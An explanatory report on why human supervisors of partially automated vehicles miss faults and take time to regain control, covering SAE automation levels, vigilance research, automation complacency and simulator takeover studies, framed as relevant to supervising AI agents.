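# How human supervisors of partially automated vehicles fail, and what that implies for supervising AI agents

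## What people are asked to do when a vehicle partly drives itself

A partially automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for stretches of a journey, while a person inside must step in when it errs. In July 2026 China's industry ministry said that 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles (presumably new ones) had systems that steer and control speed under constant human supervision, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The person in the driver's seat has gone from operating a machine to supervising one, and the main worry in research on these cars is that people tend to stop watching a machine well when it rarely fails. The same worry applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction, because people now approve or watch their work. However,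 roads are where researchers, crash investigators and regulators have examined the problem at length. What a supervisor has to do differs a good deal from one vehicle to another, and so do the ways of failing at it.

### The levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society that first published its six levels of driving automation in 2014 and has revised them several times since. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) and the technically identical *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) sort systems by how they divide the real-time work of driving between human and machine. That work includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Three of the levels matter here, and they differ in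 who must notice that something is wrong.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible for driving. SAE International uses the word "supervise" for this duty, which covers monitoring the system, correcting its mistakes and doing any driving it leaves undone. SAE's early chart *Automated driving* already grouped the lower levels under a heading that assigned the human to monitor the road.

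At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The system monitors its own performance, and the driver only has to be receptive. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored it. The driver should also react to obvious mechanical faults, such as a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to one side, even if no alert sounds, but isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

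At Level 4 the car drives itself under set conditions and can always reach a safe stop without a human taking over, so nobody on board has to notice anything. The car may prompt a passenger to drive, but the passenger can ignore the prompt. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves where the road has a clear shoulder. ISO and SAE International still class them as Level 3, because they cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere they are allowed to drive.

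The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, adds one-line descriptors that describe the human's role. The Level 2 descriptor includes the phrase "continual driver supervision necessary", and the Level 4 descriptor includes "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE International cautions that the descriptors summarize the definitions and do not replace them.

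The levels apply to whichever feature is running, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. They define the driver's duty rather than describe the driver's behavior, so someone who fails to watch the road under Level 2 automation is still classed as the driver. Carmakers use the term "Level 2-Plus", which suggests a halfway position. The chair of the SAE committee rejected that idea outright in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying that a person is either supervising or not. Whether human attention can follow such a sharp distinction is an empirical question.

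### Why a human is there at all

Developers keep a person in the loop to cover what the system cannot yet handle. A Level 2 system leaves a lot to the person, because it controls the car's motion but detects only some of what happens on the road. A Level 3 system leaves less. ISO and SAE International distinguish the ability to drive from the ability to cope when driving can no longer continue as planned, and a system can have one without the other. Their example is a traffic-jam system that drives competently until it reaches a crash scene it cannot get around, and then calls on the human.

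*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the prototype Uber was testing in 2018. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. They therefore programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the human took control. Uber did not trust the system enough to let it handle emergencies alone, so it relied on the human as the "primary countermeasure", in the NTSB's words.

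As driving software improves, the human driver has less to do, but the work doesn't necessarily get easier. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) describes a change to Full Self-Driving, the software Tesla sells to car owners. Errors that once led to an immediate hand-off, labeled "Take Over Immediately", now lead the software to keep trying to recover on its own. This happened twice on one drive from Los Angeles to New York, and the software recovered both times. Each such recovery removes an intervention that would have given the driver some practice. The driver still has to handle the problems the software can't solve, which come up less often.

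### Three supervisory roles

A safety driver (also called a vehicle operator or safety monitor) is a person whom a company employs to sit in a test or early-service automated vehicle and intervene when it errs. According to the NTSB, Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor both the road and the system, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. The operator also had to report unusual events through a tablet computer. Nobody could know in advance how much time the operator would have between a hazard becoming visible and the impact. If the operator did nothing, the car braked after a one-second pause, but only if braking within its programmed limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The design therefore relied most heavily on the operator in the worst cases. Uber changed it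 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

In some places, the supervisor is no longer inside the car. Tesla announced in January 2026 that its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had begun carrying passengers with no safety monitor on board. Hurd reports that the monitors had moved to cars following behind, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed what those cars were for. Austin was then the only city where Tesla's robotaxis ran without a supervisor on board, which implies that the company still relied on safety drivers elsewhere. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised, though Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, said only that it might be. In September Tesla began carrying passengers there in its Cybercab,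 which has no steering wheel and so would leave an ordinary safety driver little to do. The US road-safety regulator said it was evaluating the rollout, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*.

The owner of a Level 2 car has to watch in much the same way, but without an employer, operating procedures or a wage. Current examples include Ford's BlueCruise, which lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on some roads, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Level 2 driver's duties include detecting automation failures as well as hazards. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, likewise states in *Levels of automation* that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", so the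 driver is not guaranteed any time to react. If the driver does nothing, the car may keep going. In both of the crashes that the NTSB investigated, a Ford in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, and the records show no braking or steering beforehand by either the driver or the car. Some Level 2 cars will brake to a halt when the driver gives no sign of supervising, but this doesn't protect against a hazard that the system has failed to detect.

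The Level 3 user does not have to watch the road but must be ready to take over. CCAM Taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows the SAE definitions, describes a person who is qualified and able to drive, and who is receptive to takeover requests and to evident failures of the vehicle. That person may be reading or watching a film until the request comes. The car then keeps driving for what ISO and SAE International call "at least several seconds". If the user still does not respond, the vehicle can make a controlled stop in its own path, which on a motorway may mean stopping in a live lane. Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021 and Mercedes-Benz followed in 2023, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's dossier *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*. Regulators are still writing rules for the role. Global Times describes a Chinese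 standard, mandatory for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, that takes effect in July 2027.

Level 4 fleets also use remote assistants, who advise driverless cars that get stuck. The job is easy to confuse with supervision, but the assistant doesn't need to watch continuously, because the car detects the problem itself and does all the driving. In an example from SAE International, a car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The work still demands judgement, and AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, has published guidance on training and assessing remote assistants.

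### Announced takeovers and silent failures

A supervisor's chance of success depends largely on whether the car warns them. An announced takeover begins with a takeover request, which regulations call a transition demand. The time budget runs from that request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what the system can do. The takeover time runs from the request until the human's first deliberate control action. For the takeover to succeed, the takeover time must be short enough to leave time in the budget for the manoeuvre itself.

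A simple calculation shows how much that remainder matters. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the car would reach a stationary obstacle in time *B* at that speed, the driver must start braking within *B* − *v*/2*a*. At 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) and a firm braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, *v*/2*a* is about 2.2 seconds. A time budget of five seconds then leaves about 2.8 seconds for everything that has to happen before the driver touches the pedal. Even this overstates the time available, because it assumes full braking from the first instant.

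A silent failure is an automation error that comes with no warning or request to take over, so the human must notice it unaided. The time left to avoid the hazard starts shrinking as soon as the car goes wrong, whether or not anyone has noticed.

Uber's test cars produced both kinds of event, as well as some that fall in between. The NTSB explains that a car about to leave its mapped route sounded an alert in advance, then a second alert if the operator had not responded, and began to slow down. When a sensor or the software failed suddenly, the alert came only as the system disengaged, so the operator had almost no time to respond. When the car suppressed its emergency braking, no alert sounded at all. The engineers had intended this suppression, so it was not strictly an error, but the operator would have found it hard to distinguish from a silent failure.

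At Level 3, the user is free to look away because the system is expected to recognise its own limits and announce any important failure. If the system misreads the road and does not detect its mistake, it will not issue a request to take over, and a user watching a film has broken no rule. Nobody in the car is responsible for catching such an error at Level 3, whereas a human is at Level 2, however badly people may do it.

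### The steps of an intervention

SAE International divides monitoring the road into detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response. The response itself comes next. A human supervisor's task can be described more simply as looking, noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. These steps depend on one another, and the three roles are weak at different steps.

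Watching the road is the obvious weak point for the owner and the safety driver. SAE International accepts that monitoring the road does not require eyes on it at every moment, and drivers of ordinary cars also glance at signs and radios. But a manual driver who looks away for too long soon drifts out of lane, which reminds them to look back. A car that keeps its lane by itself removes that reminder, making it easier for the slow decline of attention and the complacency that psychologists study in the laboratory to develop. A Level 3 user is allowed to look elsewhere, so they cannot fail at this step until the request to take over arrives.

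A supervisor can look straight at the road and still miss a silent failure, because the sign of trouble is often something that does not happen, such as the car not beginning to slow. SAE International gives the example of a cruise control that stops keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead in a bend, which the driver notices and corrects by braking. To notice, the driver must have some idea of what the car should be doing at that moment. At Level 3, an alarm replaces most of this monitoring for the user.

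The Level 3 user probably has the most trouble with understanding the situation. The user knows from the alarm that the car needs help, but must still work out why, in a traffic scene that he or she has not been following. The owner and the safety driver know the scene better, but find it harder to tell what the car is doing. For example, they can see a stopped lorry ahead without knowing whether the car has detected it.

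That uncertainty also affects the decision to intervene. According to the NTSB, Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not for every system error or misclassified object. An operator who followed this instruction had to wait until it was fairly clear that the car would not handle the situation, and by then part of the available time had gone. No employer tells an owner to wait, but a car that has braked correctly hundreds of times gives the owner reason to expect that it will do so again. For a Level 3 user, the car's request to take over largely settles whether to intervene, and the user then has to choose between driving on and stopping the car.

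Acting looks like the easiest step, but how easy it is depends partly on the driver's starting position. In Uber's cars, any braking, steering or acceleration by the operator switched the automation off at once, and operators were supposed to have their hands already above the wheel. A BlueCruise driver may have their hands in their lap, and a Level 3 user may have to put down a laptop first. A quick action also isn't always a good one. Takeover time is measured only up to the first deliberate control action, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and brakes after three.

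## Laboratory studies of people watching for rare faults

Psychologists have studied looking and noticing for longer than the other steps of an intervention. In most of their experiments, which do not involve cars, a volunteer watches a display for a rare event and the experimenter counts the misses. There is good evidence from these studies that people miss a larger share of events as a watch goes on and when the events are rarer. The studies differ on the causes, and few of them test whether the person and the machine together miss more after the machine improves.

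### Why detection declines during a watch

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals. In the experiments he published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this drop in the detection of rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

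*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline by giving people feedback, a half-hour break or a telephone call. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a warning in the owner's manual may not solve the problem. The review also plots results from three other laboratories, where signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, detection dropped from roughly 85 to 75 percent, and in the other two from around 70 to just above 50 percent. A driver may wait weeks for a serious automation error, so these figures are better evidence that detection declines than of how much it declines on the road.

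There are two competing kinds of explanation for why people miss rare faults. Underload theories hold that the task is so monotonous that the mind wanders, while depletion theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up mental effort faster than the person can restore it.

Joel Warm and colleagues defended the depletion account in 2008, partly because volunteers rate these apparently dull tasks as demanding and stressful. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that people usually became less able to tell signals from non-signals during a watch, with an average effect size of 0.73. For some kinds of task, the loss grew sharply as events came faster, which gives the account some further support because one would expect this if each event used up some effort. For other kinds, the loss shrank slightly as events came faster, which the account does not obviously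 explain.

The telephone call supports the underload account, since answering a phone gives little rest. So does newer evidence about lapses, stretches in which a person fails to respond however obvious the signal is. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani separated lapses from other causes of missed signals and found that lapses increased with time, although discrimination also got worse. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of discrimination, and found lapses instead. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, reach a similar conclusion from 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time.

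Neither account explains all the results, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. The difference matters in practice because a depleted supervisor needs shorter shifts, while an underloaded one needs something to do.

### Signal detection and rare targets

A missed signal can mean that the observer could not tell it from the background, or that the observer had a suspicion and did not act on it. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It treats each moment as giving the observer some amount of noisy evidence that something is wrong, and the observer responds when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how far the evidence from real signals stands apart from the evidence when nothing is wrong. The criterion is the position of the threshold. If *H* is the proportion of signals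 that the observer reports and *F* is the proportion of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

A supervisor who catches 80 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of normal events has a sensitivity, or *d*′, of about 2.5. If the same person becomes more reluctant to intervene but is just as sensitive, detection can fall to 50 percent and false alarms to about 0.6 percent. Anyone who counted only the misses would think the supervisor had become worse at seeing faults.

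Becoming more reluctant can also be the right response. An observer who wants to minimize the total cost of errors should respond when the evidence favors a fault by a ratio of at least

β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where *p* is the probability of a fault. If faults become ten times rarer and the costs stay the same, β rises about tenfold. If the supervisor in the example had the right criterion to begin with, the best policy would now be to catch about 47 percent of faults. So an ideal observer, with unchanged sensitivity and no lapse of attention, would miss more than half of them.

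Researchers broadly agree that people become stricter as a watch goes on, but they still argue about whether sensitivity also falls. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that in an easy task false alarms are already close to zero and cannot fall further, so a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. They asked people to spot words for four-legged creatures and, for one group, mixed in words for other animals as decoys. When they analyzed only the targets and decoys, they still found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. In 2017, Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the argument and the method.

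People miss targets much more often when the targets are rare, even when they control the pace of the search. The signal in a vigilance task is brief, but a baggage screener or radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people cluttered images and varied the proportion that contained a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting this proportion from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the miss rate fourfold, and that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. The differences can be larger with extremely rare items. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92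 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Part of the original effect may come from haste. Observers who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times get into a rhythm and press the key before they can stop themselves. In at least one experiment, they caught such mistakes when the researchers let them correct their last answer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarizes the more usual explanation, that people adopt a stricter criterion and give up the search sooner. Giving up sooner is a poor explanation for drivers, whose search never ends. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* proposes that in moving displays, rarity instead raises the amount of evidence an object needs before it gets the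 observer's attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites two studies of driving scenes in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, such as having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

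### Complacency towards reliable automation

Participants in the experiments described so far watched for faults without help, whereas a supervisor of automation has a machine that handles nearly all the faults and leaves a few for the human. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants, explains what is wrong with this arrangement. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring for rare abnormalities, which Mackworth's results suggest a person cannot do well for more than about half an hour. Another is taking over in an emergency, which requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge also noted that if the computer decides better and faster than the operator can, even an attentive operator has no good way of checking its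 decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge argued her case without an experiment. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested her claim about monitoring on 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The volunteers kept a target centered with a joystick, managed fuel levels and supervised an automated system that watched four gauges. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. Normally the automation lit a red warning and fixed the problem itself. When it failed, it did so silently, and a green "OK" light stayed on while the needle drifted. The volunteer had ten seconds to spot the drift.

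The automation's reliability stayed constant for half the volunteers, either at 87.5 percent, which left two malfunctions per ten minutes for the human to detect, or at 56.25 percent, which left seven. For the other half, it switched between these two values every ten minutes. The variable-reliability group's detection rate rose above 80 percent after about 40 minutes, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low throughout. The gap was statistically significant from the second ten-minute block onwards. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

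Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of automation complacency, which is insufficient checking of an automated system, typically because it has seldom failed. They suggested that people who work with unchanging automation form an early opinion of it and stop revising it. In a 1993 journal article on the work, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh added that volunteers who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. Detection was poor when the volunteers also had other tasks, which the experimenters had told them to concentrate on. This matters for drivers because a Level 2 driver officially has only one job but may in practice take on a second, such as using a phone.

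In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency in terms of where attention goes when tasks compete. They reported that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when the advice is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate the two by how the automation fails. Complacency shows up when the automation gives no advice, and automation bias when it gives wrong advice. A car can fail in either way, by not braking for a stopped lorry or by steering along the wrong lane marking.

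### Losing track of the situation

A person can keep checking a system and still lack situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommended answers, and then made the program fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Situation awareness fell less when people had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing, because people remember more of a situation when they work out the answer themselves.

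A plane's safety can depend on the crew knowing what the automation is doing. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, describe the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to command a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

The study by Endsley and Kiris suggests a trade-off, in which more automation improves performance in routine operation but worsens it when the automation fails. The main statistical test of this idea, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1), while performance after a breakdown (−0.34) and situation awareness (−0.29) got worse. The trade-off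 was steepest where automation went from supplying information to choosing the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 there, though few experiments contributed to that figure. Every Level 2 car is past this point, because it chooses the steering and braking as well as carrying them out.

The individual experiments agree less than the averages suggest. Of the eleven that measured situation awareness, four found no effect of more automation and two found that it helped. One study of air traffic control found no trade-off on any measure. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones. Driving probably falls between a student's simulation and a power-station control room, so their objection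 weakens the case for applying these findings to driving but doesn't refute it.

Thackray and Touchstone also found no reliable evidence of complacency when they looked for it in simulated air traffic control in 1989, before the gauge experiment.

### Whether complacency is a mistake

According to Parasuraman and colleagues, NASA's system for coding aviation incidents defined complacency partly as an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Critics dispute the word "unjustified". Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, argued in the early 2000s that a supervisor who seldom checks a reliable system may be right to do so. On his view, researchers can call supervisors complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would, and a missed fault does not prove that they did.

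A simple model shows how the ideal changes. Suppose each check costs *k* in attention taken from something else, faults arrive at a rate λ, and an unnoticed fault costs *h* per hour. Someone who checks every *T* hours leaves a fault undiscovered for *T*/2 on average, so the total cost per hour is

*k*/*T* + λ*hT*/2.

The cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/λ*h*). If faults become ten times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes about 3.2 times longer. The model suits a slow process such as a chemical plant better than a car, because noticing a fault ten seconds late while driving can be as bad as missing it. A driver therefore has reason to check much more often than the formula implies for the same fault rate.

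The gauge experiment gives Moray's view mixed support. A rational sampler would have checked the less reliable automation nearly twice as often as the more reliable one, because it left seven faults to find instead of two. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the two subgroups. The variable-reliability group also detected more failures without doing worse at tracking or fuel management, so the others could apparently have checked more often with little harm to those tasks. However, with only about six people in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured only what people detected, and testing Moray's claim requires a record of where they looked.

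Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different objection in 2004. They argued that "complacency" replaces one label with another. An investigator who finds that an operator missed something calls the operator complacent, and the only evidence for the complacency is the miss. The label then makes a design problem look like a character defect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the complaint to the whole discipline, arguing that it treats human variability as a liability even though many of its solutions depend on that variability. The charge of circularity has force against accident reports, but less against an experiment that assigns people to different kinds of automation, because the experimenter controls the cause. Even so, such an experiment attributes the misses to the automation's pattern of reliability, which is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel would want.

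### When worse detection means more missed faults

A drop in the share of faults a driver detects does not prove net harm, because faults may also have become rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's faults fall from 10 to 1 per 1,000 hours, and that its driver, made complacent by the improvement, now detects 50 percent of them instead of 80 percent. The driver then misses 0.5 faults per 1,000 hours instead of 2. Complacency still increases the number of missed faults, because a driver who had stayed at 80 percent would miss only 0.2.

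No drop in detection could cancel the gain in this case. A driver who noticed nothing at all would miss 1 fault per 1,000 hours, which is half the old figure. More generally, if the fault rate goes from λ₁ to λ₂ and detection goes from *D*₁ to *D*₂, the driver misses more faults than before only when

*D*₂ < 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(1 − *D*₁).

If *D*₁ is 80 percent, the right-hand side is positive only when the fault rate falls by less than a factor of five. The break-even points below are for a car that began with 10 faults per 1,000 hours.

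| Faults per 1,000 hours after the improvement | The driver misses more than before if detection falls below |
|---|---|
| 8 | 75 percent |
| 5 | 60 percent |
| 4 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 33 percent |
| 2 or fewer | No such rate |

Small improvements in reliability are therefore riskier than large ones. If a car goes from 10 faults to 8, it may seem much better to its owner. But if the owner then catches only 70 percent of faults instead of 80, the average number missed rises from 2 to 2.4.

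The gauge experiment gives a rough real example of the favorable case. If the two constant-reliability subgroups really detected equal shares of the failures left to them, the people with the better automation missed about two-sevenths as many failures as the people with the worse automation.

The calculation counts every missed fault as equally serious. Engineers tend to fix common and simple errors first, so the faults that remain may be worse or harder to spot. In the original example, the benefit would disappear if each missed fault did more than four times as much damage as before, or if the system were used for more than four times as many hours.

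Faults may also be spread unevenly. When Parasuraman and colleagues switched their automation off, people who had become used to a handful of failures faced 16 in ten minutes. Drivers can face a similar jump when they move from a dry motorway into heavy rain. Suppose a car produces 1 fault per 1,000 hours in good weather and 10 in rain, and that the driver, whose habits formed in good weather, detects half of them in both. In rain the driver misses 5 per 1,000 hours, against 2 with the old car. The overall total would exceed the old one only if it rained for more than a third of all driving time, but a driver who sets off in a storm is worse off on that trip than in the old car.

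## Simulator and test-track studies of taking back control

The laboratory studies mostly measured whether people noticed a fault. Researchers have also run well over a hundred experiments on automated driving, which usually sound an alarm so that the driver doesn't have to notice the fault, then measure how quickly and how well the driver acts. Drivers take about three seconds on average to respond, but that average is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow them.

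### The standard experiment

In a typical simulator study, a volunteer practises switching the automation on and off, then lets the car drive while reading, typing or playing a game. After some minutes the car issues a takeover request, usually a tone and an icon on a screen. A hazard appears at about the same moment, often a stationary vehicle in the lane. In *Highly automated driving*, a recent study, volunteers read a text on a side screen and had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button.

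The researchers then measure takeover time and, less often, the quality of the takeover, such as how hard the driver swerved or how close the car came to a collision. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. All reported takeover times, but only eight reported how many drivers crashed.

Many later studies took their definition of a deliberate action from *Take over!*, a 2013 experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. To exclude accidental touches, it counted only steering of more than 2 degrees or braking of at least 10 percent of pedal travel. The volunteers were BMW employees, who did a visual search task on a screen while the simulated car drove along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. After about 14 minutes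 it signalled, just as the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash in the lane, either five or seven seconds away.

Drivers given five seconds to respond braked after 2.1 seconds on average and steered after 2.3. Those given seven seconds braked after 3.1 and steered after 3.7, so at least half of the extra two seconds passed before they acted. A comparison group driving manually encountered the same crash without an alarm and reacted in roughly half the time. The groups were small, with 28 drivers using automation and 13 driving manually in the analysis.

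In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control during ordinary motorway driving, with no hazard present, after either monitoring the system or reading. Participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The median was 4.6 seconds after monitoring and 6.1 seconds after reading, as Jarosch, Gold and colleagues report in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*.

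The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *uk team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, so surprise does not explain the slowest times. But nothing forced drivers to hurry, and one who took 25 seconds might have taken back control in five if a lorry had been stopped ahead. The experiment shows how long people take without time pressure, which is what matters for a planned handover at a motorway exit.

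### What the pooled studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, and the highest came from a study in which the takeover request was a 60-second countdown.

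Zhang and colleagues studied what makes drivers faster or slower to take back control by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which holds most other things constant. Each result below is based on 4 to 17 studies.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
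| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert with no task | +1.19 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of warning come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though several experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70.

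The effect of the time budget suggests that drivers partly choose how quickly they take over. Drivers with more time check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they act. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from earlier research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond. A mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds therefore includes both drivers who responded as fast as they could and drivers who saw no need to.

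Handheld devices seem to delay takeover mainly because the driver has to put them down. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment on real roads in which people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, against 3.5 seconds for people playing Tetris on a mounted screen. The two tasks were probably about equally demanding mentally. People who had been feeling for an object in a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds. Holding a device also delays steering more than braking, since the driver's feet are free.

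A driver who is looking at something else may not see a purely visual warning. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues cite, late detection of such warnings raised the 95th percentile of reaction times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. One in twenty drivers therefore took more than 20 seconds, although most may have responded at an ordinary speed.

A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues identified much the same influences, namely the secondary task, the situation, earlier takeovers and the time available. A more recent meta-analysis of 51 studies also found that drivers take over later when they have more time, by 1.8 percent per extra second. Alerts were associated with takeover times about 65 percent shorter, but urgent requests were associated with times 37 percent longer. The result for urgent requests contradicts Zhang and colleagues and seems inconsistent with the meta-analysis's own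 finding about available time. The meta-analysis also associated heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had to consider other road users.

Correlations across studies can mislead here, because experimenters who choose an urgent scenario tend to change other things too. Comparisons of time budgets within experiments deserve more weight, so urgency probably speeds drivers up. The effect of traffic is less certain.

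### Why the slowest drivers set the requirement

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages of different experimental conditions varied, not how much individual drivers differed. For 397 of the conditions, Zhang and colleagues also had the spread among individual drivers, which correlated strongly with the mean (0.82). Similarly, in a smaller experiment by Gold and colleagues, increasing the time budget from five to seven seconds raised the mean braking time by half and nearly doubled its standard deviation, from 0.34 to 0.66 seconds. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers even more.

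Some takeovers also take much longer than most. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed time budget can suit all drivers.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres every second, and it needs 93 metres to stop if the driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The table shows how far the car travels before the driver acts, and how far away a stationary obstacle must be for the driver to stop in time. The last column assumes invented but plausible takeover times, with a mean of 3 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a long tail of slow responses (a lognormal distribution).

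| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance needed to stop | Drivers per 1,000 who take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 108 metres | 201 metres | about 410 |
| 7 seconds | 252 metres | 345 metres | about 20 |
| 10 seconds | 360 metres | 453 metres | about 3 |

If a carmaker allowed only the average of 3 seconds, about 410 in every 1,000 drivers would be unable to stop in time. Allowing 7 seconds would reduce that to about 20. Reducing it to 3 would require the car to detect the obstacle 108 metres farther away, which may be beyond the range of its sensors, especially in a bend or in rain. The required detection distance therefore depends mostly on the slowest drivers, even though they hardly affect the average.

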